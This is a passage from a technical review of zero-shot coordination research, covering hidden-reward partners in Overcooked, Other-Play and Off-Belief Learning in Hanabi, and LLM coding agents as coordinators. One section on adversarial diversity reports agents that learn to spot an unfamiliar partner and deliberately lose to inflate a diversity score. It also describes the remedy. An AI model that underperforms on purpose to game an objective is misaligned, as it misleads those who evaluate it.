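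*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unseen partners, uses a measure that falls to zero if two selected policies have the same event counts. It applies this measure to each partner's best response instead of the partner itself, because partners that behave differently can require similar responses. For example, a partner that wanders about and one that stands in a corner both leave all the cooking to the agent. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses the same procedure to choose 12 test partners per kitchen.

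HSP combines its 18 biased partners with 18 trained on the ordinary score using Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which encourages the policies in a population to differ. These 18 are six policies, each saved at the start, middle and end of training to provide partners of different skill levels.

The final agent trains on the ordinary score with partners drawn at random from these 36. Its network has memory, so it can infer a partner's preferences from the partner's actions so far. During training, the critic also receives the partner's identity, an idea taken from Tang and colleagues, but the agent never does. Unlike RPG, HSP does not fine-tune the biased partners on the original reward, since that would remove the preferences the agent must learn to handle.

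### Any fixed policy has a hidden reward

Yu and colleagues justify the use of hidden rewards with a lemma stating that, for any fixed policy π, some hidden reward makes π an equilibrium strategy. The proof can begin by pairing π with a teammate that plays a best response to it under the ordinary score, so the teammate can't gain by changing its policy. It then suffices to find a hidden reward under which the player using π can't gain by changing policy either.

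If π always takes the same action in a given situation, the hidden reward can be 1 for that action and 0 for any other. The player then gets the maximum reward at every step by following π, whatever its teammate does, which proves the lemma for such policies.

People are less predictable. Suppose a cook fetches an onion 70 per cent of the time and a tomato 30 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 for either choice would make this policy optimal, but always fetching an onion would earn just as much, so training would have no reason to settle on 70:30. The published proof gets round this by giving the player a bonus of α times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. If π gives every action some probability, a suitable reward for action *a* in situation *s* is then

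*R*_w(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a* | *s*).

The expected reward plus the bonus is zero if the player copies π exactly, and negative otherwise. With α = 1, the reward is −0.36 for fetching an onion and −1.20 for fetching a tomato. A cook who always fetches onions gets −0.36 and no bonus, while one who follows π, fetching onions 70% of the time and tomatoes 30%, gets −0.61 on average plus a bonus of 0.61, for a total of zero.

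Without the bonus, the lemma has an even simpler proof. If the hidden reward is always zero, no policy earns more than any other, so every policy is an equilibrium strategy. The lemma therefore gives little evidence about whether training under hidden rewards will produce humanlike partners. It also allows rewards that specify the right action in every situation, while HSP uses a few weights on events. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen where two cooks circle a central counter, a person might always walk clockwise. A reward for matching that person's actions would produce the habit, but none of HSP's weights depends on direction.

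A related theorem in the paper states that, for some distribution of hidden rewards, the best agent is also nearly the best possible agent for real people. The proof builds this distribution from the true distribution of human policies, which is unknown.

The lemma also doesn't cover partners who adapt. A partner with a fixed policy can respond to anything currently visible in the kitchen, so it can step aside when the agent blocks the way. But it can't remember that the agent has already spoiled two tomato soups and cook onions instead. The proof would still work if the state included the history of the game, but the hidden reward might then have to depend on that history, and HSP's hidden reward does not.

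### Tests with programs

The researchers compared HSP with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and a third method that also encourages variety. Each method used 36 partners, but only HSP trained any of them to maximize something other than the ordinary score.

HSP had little advantage with Carroll and colleagues' human models, networks trained to imitate recorded human play. It averaged about 160 points in Coordination Ring and 107 in Counter Circuit, compared with 163 and 110 for MEP. In a third kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, it was ahead by 9 points in one position and 13 in the other. These models are a limited test of adapting to preferences. Yu and colleagues measured each player's share of the cooking and deliveries and found that the models covered only part of the range seen in human games.

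The differences were larger with scripted partners, which are simple programs that each follow one strong preference. These are average scores per game over five training runs.

| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | Best of the three baselines | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, delivers soup the other half | 180.4 | 234.6 |
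| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions on counters | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 124.0 | 121.2 |

With the partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, the baselines scored between 15.6 and 23.3, or about one soup per game, while HSP scored 277.9, or about 14 soups.

Some of this success comes from the researchers' knowledge that tomatoes were the problem. In Distant Tomato, the possible weights were 0, 10 and 20 for picking up a tomato and −5, 0 and 5 for picking up an onion, so the tomato weight is higher in seven of the nine combinations and lower in one. The final agent also received extra rewards for helping with tomatoes, including 10 points for fetching one when a partly filled pot contained only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying one. In the other kitchens, such extra rewards faded to zero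 during training, but here they fell only by half.

The paper lists these extra rewards as part of the training for all methods, so they don't explain the gap by themselves. An agent whose partners always cook onions has few chances to earn a reward for helping with tomato soup. The comparison is good evidence that the biased partners mattered, but it doesn't show whether HSP would have learned to help with tomatoes from the score alone.

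### Tests with people

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, over 90 per cent of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four agents, one from each method, and ranked them by how helpful they were. Each volunteer then played 24 games with instructions to score as high as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could contribute little.

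People preferred HSP to every other agent in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, Coordination Ring, they ranked MEP higher, even though they reported that only the HSP agent made way when the two cooks blocked each other. The similar results across kitchens are more convincing than any single comparison, which is weak evidence with 12 people per kitchen. If people had no preference, a split of at least 9 to 3 would still occur about 15 per cent of the time.

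When people tried to score as high as possible, HSP did clearly better in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit it averaged about 157 points, compared with 136 for the best baseline, and it passed onions across the counter more often. In Many Orders, which has three recipes and three pots, it averaged 383 points, compared with 324. It collected 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the other agents rarely used.

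In Distant Tomato, the kitchen used to motivate the method, HSP had the lowest average score of the four agents, with 319 points compared with 336 for Fictitious Co-Play. Scores varied so much from game to game that this difference could be chance, but HSP showed no sign of the very large advantage it had with the scripted partner. One likely reason is that people who want a high score can cook onion soup, which all four agents handle well.

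HSP still behaved differently from the other agents when people used tomatoes, adding a correct ingredient to a pot partly filled with tomatoes 1.41 times per game, while the others never did. It also made fewer wrong additions, 0.21 per game compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. Yu and colleagues treat people's opinions of the agents as more important than the score, because someone who likes making tomato soup may not be trying to maximize points. That priority is reasonable for an assistant, but HSP's benefit then depends on how many people have such preferences and keep them when the score matters.

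### Filtering and batch size

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of removing near-duplicates by keeping all 36 biased partners along with the 18 from MEP. This larger population reduced HSP's average score with the human models from 160 to 139 points in Coordination Ring and from 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit. They concluded that duplicates make it harder for the agent to generalize.

Another of their experiments shows that near-duplicates alone can't explain the drop. When they kept all 36 biased partners and left out the MEP ones, the agent averaged 158 and 97 points in the same kitchens. It did much better than with the population of 54, although both populations had as many biased near-duplicates. A larger population might need more training, but doubling the population from 36 to 72 made little difference to the other methods.

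The final agent also needs a large batch of games for each update. With 50 or 100 parallel games, training became unstable and failed in three of the five kitchens, so the researchers used 300. They attribute the instability to the variety of partners. An action that helps a tomato cook may hurt an onion cook, so an update based on a small sample of partners can mislead the policy.

### Preferences outside the list

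HSP can only produce preferences that some combination of its events can express, and someone has to choose those events for each game, a limit that Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They made sure that the scripted partners were not in the training population, and showed that the scripted partners' event counts were further from those of the nearest other partner than was typical for the biased partners. But a scripted partner's counts can be far from the others' simply because it triggers one of the randomized events, such as putting tomatoes in pots, unusually often. A partner with a preference that the events don't capture, such as always walking clockwise, would be a harder test.

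HSP might also help simply because its agent has trained in a wider range of situations, even if it has learned little about what its partners want. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues measured large cross-play losses in Counter Circuit and attributed most such failures to agents meeting situations that never came up in training. Training with a partner that leaves onions on every counter would expose an agent to many situations it would otherwise not see.

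Another limit is the amount of training HSP requires. For each kitchen, it trains 36 biased pairs and discards half of the biased partners before it starts training the final agent. Yu and colleagues suggest narrowing the search with a distribution of rewards learned from human data.

### Later methods

Some later methods keep the event weights but choose them more carefully. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) divided the range of each weight into ten equal parts and drew one value from each, so that ten reward functions covered the range evenly. They also tried choosing weights with a neural network that predicts which ones will score well, and with a language model given the results of 41 earlier trials. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents trained using the evenly spread weights earned 131 points with unseen partners,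 compared with 86 for random weights and 27 for HSP.

The difference from HSP is hard to interpret because each of the new agents combined ten networks that voted on every action. Voting alone raised the baseline's score in that kitchen from 21 to 67. The comparison with random weights is fairer, since both agents used voting. The even-coverage agent also scored higher in the other two kitchens, by 19 and 29 per cent.

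Language models can also replace the list of events. *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe a new way of playing and write a reward function for it. The method keeps the trained partner only if its behavior matches the description and differs from that of earlier partners.

A reward meant to encourage a behavior may not produce it. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) compared partners trained on rewards from a language model with partners that the model programmed directly. The same model judged from game records whether each partner followed its description. In Overcooked, the trained partners did so in 41 per cent of games and the programmed ones in 63 per cent. Agents trained with the programmed partners also scored higher with unseen partners, but the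 researchers did not test the agents with people.

Other researchers have worked on recognizing a partner's preferences during play. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains partners on HSP-style hidden rewards and records each partner's games with its best response. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns from these records to predict what the best response would do. It can then adjust to a new partner over several games without further training. Human participants also preferred it as a partner. But the unseen partners in the automated tests came from the same family of event rewards as the training partners, so those tests don't show how well it handles preferences outside that family.

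Adapting to a partner who changes strategy during a game remains difficult. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent that infers its partner's strategy and adjusts to it. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that followed a different strategy, the reward fell noticeably in the second half.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) comes closer to learning hidden rewards from data. In a simplified kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work each shift, its method uses the chefs' behavior to infer separately what each chef wants and how much that chef cares about the other's reward. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI and set how much it valued its partner's reward. Under their method, raising this setting reliably benefited the partner. Under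 a competing method that did not separate the two motives properly, raising it brought no improvement and sometimes left the partner worse off.

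## Hanabi: conventions that pay the same

Hidden rewards can model a partner with different goals, but two Hanabi agents with the same goal and equal skill can still fail as a team because they have learned different meanings for the same hints.

Suppose one trained pair uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint to mean "discard your newest card", while another pair does the reverse. Every colour has the same cards and earns the same points, so swapping red and blue turns one pair's strategy into the other's without changing the expected score.

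Now a player from the first pair joins a player from the second. The first player sees that the other's newest card is a yellow 1, which the team needs, and gives a red hint. The other player discards the card. Later the first player gives a blue hint to get the other to discard a useless card. The other player plays it instead, which costs the team a life, and the game ends after three such mistakes.

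In the stag hunt, a researcher can identify the better equilibrium by comparing scores in the original game, but here the scores are tied. Random feature weights don't help much, because both pairs make the same number of successful plays, discards and hints on average. A weight on red hints alone could break the tie, but another researcher might choose a weight that favours the other convention. Training against every possible code is also impractical, because a code that uses the five colours to point to the five cards in a player's hand has 120 equally good versions, and it is only one of many kinds of code.

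### Randomizing labels instead of rewards

Hu and colleagues proposed a method called Other-Play, which leaves the rewards alone and randomizes the labels. It starts from the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximizes

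E_φ[ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels renamed accordingly. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own random rearrangement of the colours in every episode. A card that one agent sees as red may look green to the other. A code that gives red and blue different meanings then fails in training, just as it would with a stranger.

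Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever, and if they pull the same one, both get its reward. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on a lever that gives 1, but nothing distinguishes the nine, so separate runs settle on different ones. Agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the nine levers during training, so an agent that pulls one of them also averages 0.11 in training. The shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, so two agents that both pull it always get 0.9.

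The best policy under this objective isn't always the one that learning reaches. Suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the rest. Playing with a relabelled copy of itself, it earns

0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9

on average. This has one peak at *q* = 1, worth 0.9, and another at *q* = 0, worth 0.11, and the boundary between their basins is at *q* ≈ 0.11. An agent that starts by pulling all ten levers equally often has *q* = 0.1, slightly on the wrong side. Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents did end up at the 0.9 lever, but exact gradient ascent from that starting point would not. Randomizing labels changes which outcomes are worth reaching, and a learner can still miss the best one, as in the stag hunt.

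### Other-Play's scores in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method. They also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or neither. They trained 12 agents per method, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
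|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores by about 13 points. Card prediction alone raised cross-play scores more, although it randomizes nothing. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to rely on what the hints literally reveal.

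One SAD agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed codes of this kind by shuffling the colours during training. But one agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling doesn't affect that code because it treats all colours alike.

The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Each deck went to two different people, one for each agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points scored before they lost all their lives. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. This is good evidence of an improvement, although the teams still lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games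 with the Other-Play agent.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents trained with the same code coordinate better than agents built by strangers. They trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game, using 11 implementations that differed in details such as the network and the learning-rate schedule. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from the others. Separate seeds were therefore a fair stand-in for separate programmers in this test, though the result may not hold for other methods or games.

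### Unknown symmetries and remaining ties

Other-Play needs someone to list the game's symmetries, which is easy for coloured cards but much harder for most other tasks. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding symmetries automatically is computationally hard. Their method doesn't need them. It trains a sequence of policies, each learning to play with the one before it, and reaches competitive scores.

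Even with a complete list of symmetries, Other-Play can leave several conventions tied. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a game with two identical levers and two rounds, in which a match earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1. The players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either rule treats the two levers alike and earns 0.5 on average, so Other-Play does not favour one over the other. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5.

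*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses both problems by learning the symmetries from returns. It searches for transformations of a policy that leave its expected score unchanged, including some that no renaming of the game would produce. In Hanabi, the researchers learned 11 transformations and used them in place of the colour permutations. The resulting policies averaged 23.59 points on the Other-Play objective and 23.34 after a learned transformation was applied, so the transformations preserve the score only approximately. The method may also miss some of the game's exact symmetries.

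A simpler approach, which needs no symmetries, is to increase the entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable choices that many policy-gradient programs include. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, raised the bonus's weight, α, from 0.01 to 0.05 in an otherwise standard PPO program. In two-player Hanabi, cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, cross-play scores rose from 0.31 to 24.10. After training, the agents always took their most probable action, so they played less randomly than in training.

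Forkel and colleagues proved that when α is large enough, exact policy gradient leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, at least for policies small enough to store as a table. Renaming the colours can't change a unique solution, so that solution must treat all colours alike. At the solution, each action's probability is proportional to exp(*Q*/α), where *Q* is the return the agent expects from that action. This is the formula for a quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1/α.

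When the weight α on the entropy bonus is above about 0.23, the only equilibrium left in the main stag hunt is on the hare side. A large entropy bonus removes arbitrary codes, but it can also remove good equilibria that depend on a reliable partner. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only by raising α so far that the agents could hardly learn to play.

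### Taking hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changed how agents interpret each other's past actions. In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on the policy of the player who gives it, and that policy depends on how the partner interprets the hint. Any convention in which the two are consistent works, so separate runs reach different conventions. Off-Belief Learning fixes the meaning of past actions before training starts.

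The researcher first chooses a base policy, usually one that acts at random. A second network, the belief model, learns to guess a player's own cards from the history of the game, assuming the base policy took every past action. At each turn in training, the program draws a possible hand from the belief model, simulates the next moves with the current policy, and uses the simulated reward as the learning target. A random player would hint green whether or not the green cards were useful, so an agent that receives this hint learns only which of its cards are green.

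The agent treats only past moves as random and expects its partner to play well from now on, so giving the partner literal information is worthwhile. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with a small game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob can guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can use a light to signal at no loss of points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point.

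In self-play, Alice and Bob learn a code for the light and score 10. In half of the runs they learn the opposite code, so cross-play scores average about zero. Under Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as random. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he declines to guess and gets 0.5. For Alice, the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and showing Bob the animal is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so every Alice trained this way shows him the animal. If she had also expected Bob's future guess to be random, she would have ended the game.

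Forkel and colleagues used a similar game to show where a large entropy bonus fails. When showing the animal carries an 8-point penalty, it still earns 2 points if Bob always guesses correctly, compared with 1 for ending the game. But a bonus large enough to prevent a code also makes Bob guess wrong too often, so Alice ends the game.

Off-Belief Learning has a unique solution for any given base policy, so in theory separate runs always agree. Researchers can repeat the training, using the trained policy as the next base. A level 2 agent interprets hints as if a level 1 agent had given them, and assumes they are probably useful. Conventions therefore return one step at a time, in the same order in every run. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The human imitator is a network Hu and colleagues trained on games played by people.

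| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an agent that uses rank hints | With an agent that uses colour hints | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

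At level 1, a team can score almost 21 points with practically no conventions, and the later levels add about three. Other-Play's results show how misleading cross-play scores can be. Its agents consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. They scored well with each other and with the rank-hint agent, which was itself an Other-Play agent, but scored only 4.05 with the agent that used colour hints. Shuffling colours can't make an agent choose between rank hints and colour hints, so the preference came from elsewhere in training.

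*The Convention Gap* (2026) introduced a direct way to measure reliance on conventions. It calculates the exact probability that each played card will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players who fail less often than this are probably getting extra information from conventions, although a partner who simply hints useful cards also lowers the failure rate. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points for level 1, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people.

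People and level 5 differed mostly in plays where the hint had pointed to a different card from the one played, as in the red and blue example. After such a colour hint, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5. Level 5 used the conventions less than people did but scored higher, with an average of 24.16 compared with 18.52.

Off-Belief Learning also can't choose between identical levers when both players move at once, because there is no past action to interpret. It prevents agents from forming a convention during a game, since they keep interpreting a partner's earlier actions through the base policy. It is also slow to train. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor to train a single agent up to level 6.

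### Choosing a convention in words

If two conventions earn the same score, a designer can also use information from outside the game to choose between them. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), by Hu and Sadigh, does this with an instruction in plain English. One instruction tells the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner has just revealed, and another tells it to do the same for rank.

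A language model takes the instruction and short descriptions of the situation and the available actions, and estimates which actions fit. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn a high score while staying close to these estimates. The estimates only need to favour one convention early in training, even if they don't amount to a good strategy, because the agent then learns from the game's rewards to use that convention well. Hu and Sadigh obtained both the colour convention and the rank convention this way, with two different learning algorithms.

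In the tests with people, teams did much better when the human player knew the instruction. This is easier than coordinating with a stranger, because the human has been told the convention. It is also often realistic, since the maker of an assistant can explain the convention to its users. Reward randomization may find a new convention but doesn't explain it, so someone still has to work it out from the agent's behavior.

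### Counterfeit conventions

An agent could prepare for strangers by training with partners that follow many different conventions. One way to produce such partners is to reward a new policy π′ for doing well with itself and badly with an existing policy π:

*J*(π′, π′) − λ*J*(π′, π),

where λ sets how much failure with the existing policy counts. Two policies with incompatible conventions would do well on this measure. Unfortunately, so would two policies with the same convention, if one of them loses on purpose.

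Cui, Lupu and colleagues describe this failure in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023). The new agent learns to recognize an unfamiliar partner, and then sabotages the game by playing cards it knows are unplayable. Suppose an existing pair averages 24 points. A new pair could copy all of its conventions but begin each game with an unusual hint that calls for a particular reply. When the reply comes, the new agents play normally and score nearly 24. When it doesn't, they deliberately lose all their lives and score zero. The cross-play scores suggest a completely new convention, although the new pair has added only the opening hint and its reply. An agent trained with such partners would learn nothing useful about other ways of giving hints.

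Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, prevents the agent from telling which partner it has. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains how this works. Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so the same moves could have come from either partner if the hidden cards were different. The training program reinterprets the hidden cards so that what the agent observes is equally likely to have come from self-play or cross-play. Sabotage would then lower the agent's score with its own partner just as often. To fail only with the stranger, the agent has to use hints that only its own partner understands.

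This remedy depends on hidden information, so there is nothing to reinterpret in a game like Overcooked, where both players can see everything. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* also objects that, even without outright sabotage, agents can give up a few points in self-play to lose many more in cross-play. The resulting policies differ only because the objective rewards differences. The paper's own method allows a policy to do worse in cross-play only when the change helps in self-play.

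### Human stand-ins

An agent's scores with other programs may not predict how well it plays with people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* aims to make testing with humanlike partners cheap and repeatable. Its researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, where players follow the published H-Group conventions. They trained networks to imitate the human moves, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitation.

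The second step was necessary because the imitators played badly in unfamiliar situations. The three-player imitators lost all their lives in 66 to 76 per cent of games, while the improved versions did so in fewer than 1 per cent. The final two-player stand-ins chose the same move as the human player 63 per cent of the time, a rate 3 to 8 percentage points lower than that of the pure imitators.

The researchers keep the stand-ins on their own server and limit each entrant to 1,000 games so that nobody can train against them. They have released 3,079 of the human games. These were the first two-player results, and losing all three lives scored zero.

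| Agent | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator trained on the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| PPO self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | 5.43 | 0 |

The stand-ins averaged 22.76 with each other. Off-Belief Learning came close to that without using any human games. Other-Play's median was five points above its average because it often played well but sometimes failed completely. DeepSeek-R1 lost all its lives in at least half of its two-player games, although it was among the best agents with three players. It played only 100 games per setting because of the cost.

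The stand-ins represent people who have studied the same system of conventions, which makes them easier to predict than a random group of players. The researchers had not yet tested them against real people. An earlier study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), used human partners. Two agents trained with human data outscored experts with more than 500 hours of experience when each played with a wide range of strangers. The experts did better when their partners were also experts. Many of them usually play with people they know and discuss strategy after each game, so they played the test without one of their normal advantages.

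### Language models in 2026

Language models are trained on text about human conventions, which might help them choose the same one as a stranger. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that models often fail to coordinate when no convention exists. In their version of the cat and dog game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a lit bulb naturally meant "cat", while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it meant "dog". Both models had been told that their partner was unfamiliar. When every agent was given a short written rule against arbitrary conventions, they gave up some reward for the safe option instead. In a reduced version of Hanabi, a common mistake was to assume that a partner would hint only cards worth playing.

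In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had newer models write programs to play full Hanabi. They told each model to make its program work with independently written partners, and gave it two hours to write the program, test it in self-play and revise it. In some runs, they also gave the model the first level of the H-Group conventions as text. The last column of the table shows scores with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows the same conventions and was written by members of the Hanabi community.

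| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human stand-ins | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
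| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The high-entropy agents had nearly perfect cross-play but did badly with both humanlike partners, because they had all learned the same way of playing and it differed from the human one. The language models' programs scored lower with each other but much higher with Will-Hanabi, even when the researchers supplied no conventions. The models probably knew some already, since four of them earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recall when Chirra and colleagues tested them on the H-Group conventions.

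Written conventions helped greatly with Will-Hanabi but made little difference with the human stand-ins, where Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by about a point. This may be because Will-Hanabi was set to follow exactly the rules in the text, while the people whose games trained the stand-ins mixed those rules with more advanced ones.

The last row combines a written convention with self-play, much as Hu and Sadigh had done. It shows a neural network trained by self-play with a high entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from the moves of GPT-6 Astra's program. The network got its convention from the program and learned through self-play to keep track of a long history of hints, which the programs had probably done poorly. When paired with Will-Hanabi, the network scored higher than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself.

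## What a failed pairing of separately trained agents shows

Hu and colleagues could explain why their Hanabi agents failed together because they had examined the agents' play and found the codes. Gessler and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of a large drop in score from self-play to cross-play. The agents may be poorly trained, they may play well only in situations that their own partners tend to create, or they may follow incompatible conventions. Researchers often have only the scores, and they take such a drop as proof of incompatible conventions.

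Poor training is the easiest of these to spot, since a poorly trained agent usually does badly with its own partner too. One such agent can still distort the average cross-play score, because in a group of 12 it takes part in 11 of the 66 possible pairings. Hu and colleagues also reported their cross-play scores with the worst agent left out.

Brittle play is harder to recognize. In Cramped Room, the simplest Overcooked kitchen, a person who leaves plates on several counters can make Carroll and colleagues' published agents get stuck. Gessler and colleagues saw such agents stand in a corner, or keep picking up an onion and putting it back, even though they could still do every step needed to make the next soup.

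### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which brittleness is the only possible cause of failure. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of *N* buttons. Bob sees which of 2*N* bulbs lights up and guesses the animal. Both get 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. With three buttons, numbered 0 to 2, a cat can light bulb 0, 2 or 4, and a dog can light bulb 1, 3 or 5.

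| Alice presses | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Button 0 | Bulb 0 | Bulb 1 |
| Button 1 | Bulb 2 | Bulb 3 |
| Button 2 | Bulb 4 | Bulb 5 |

An even bulb always means a cat and an odd one a dog. Alice can't hide the answer or put it in code, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

The researchers trained ten pairs separately, and the agents still failed when they swapped partners. Once one button reliably earns 10 points, Alice has no reason to press another. If she settles on button 0, her Bob learns what bulbs 0 and 1 mean and gets little practice with the rest. If he is then paired with an Alice from another run who presses button 2, he sees a bulb he never learned to read. When the researchers instead trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he saw every bulb and scored perfectly with all ten other Alices.

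The scores alone could not have shown this. In the earlier cat and dog game, where a light can mean either animal, agents score 10 in self-play and about zero in cross-play. A Bob who guesses blindly at unfamiliar bulbs would get the same two scores. But one Bob can be right with every Alice in the Button Game, while in the cat and dog game no Bob can be right from the first guess with both of two Alices who use opposite codes.

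The game also shows a weakness in using Nash equilibrium to count conventions. Every trained pair that scores 10 is at an equilibrium, because nobody can do better, whatever Bob would do at bulbs that never light. Ten pairs can therefore be at ten technically different equilibria while differing only in which situations they have practised.

### Starting from unfamiliar positions

To find out how much of Overcooked's cross-play gap has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen in ordinary self-play, and ten more with a wider range of starting positions. Before each of ten rounds of training, they paired every agent in the second group with every other and saved every tenth position from the resulting games. Each agent in that group then trained with a copy of itself, starting every episode from a randomly chosen saved position. Both groups trained for the same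 number of steps.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Self-play with added starts | Cross-play with added starts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

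Different agents never trained together, so they could not work out a shared convention. The mixed pairings supplied only starting states: where the cooks stood, what they held and what was in the pots. From there, each agent earned reward for coordinating with a copy of itself. If one run's cooks circled the ring clockwise and another's anticlockwise, joint training would push them to agree on a direction. Without it, each run's cooks could keep their own direction and learn only how to recover from awkward starting states.

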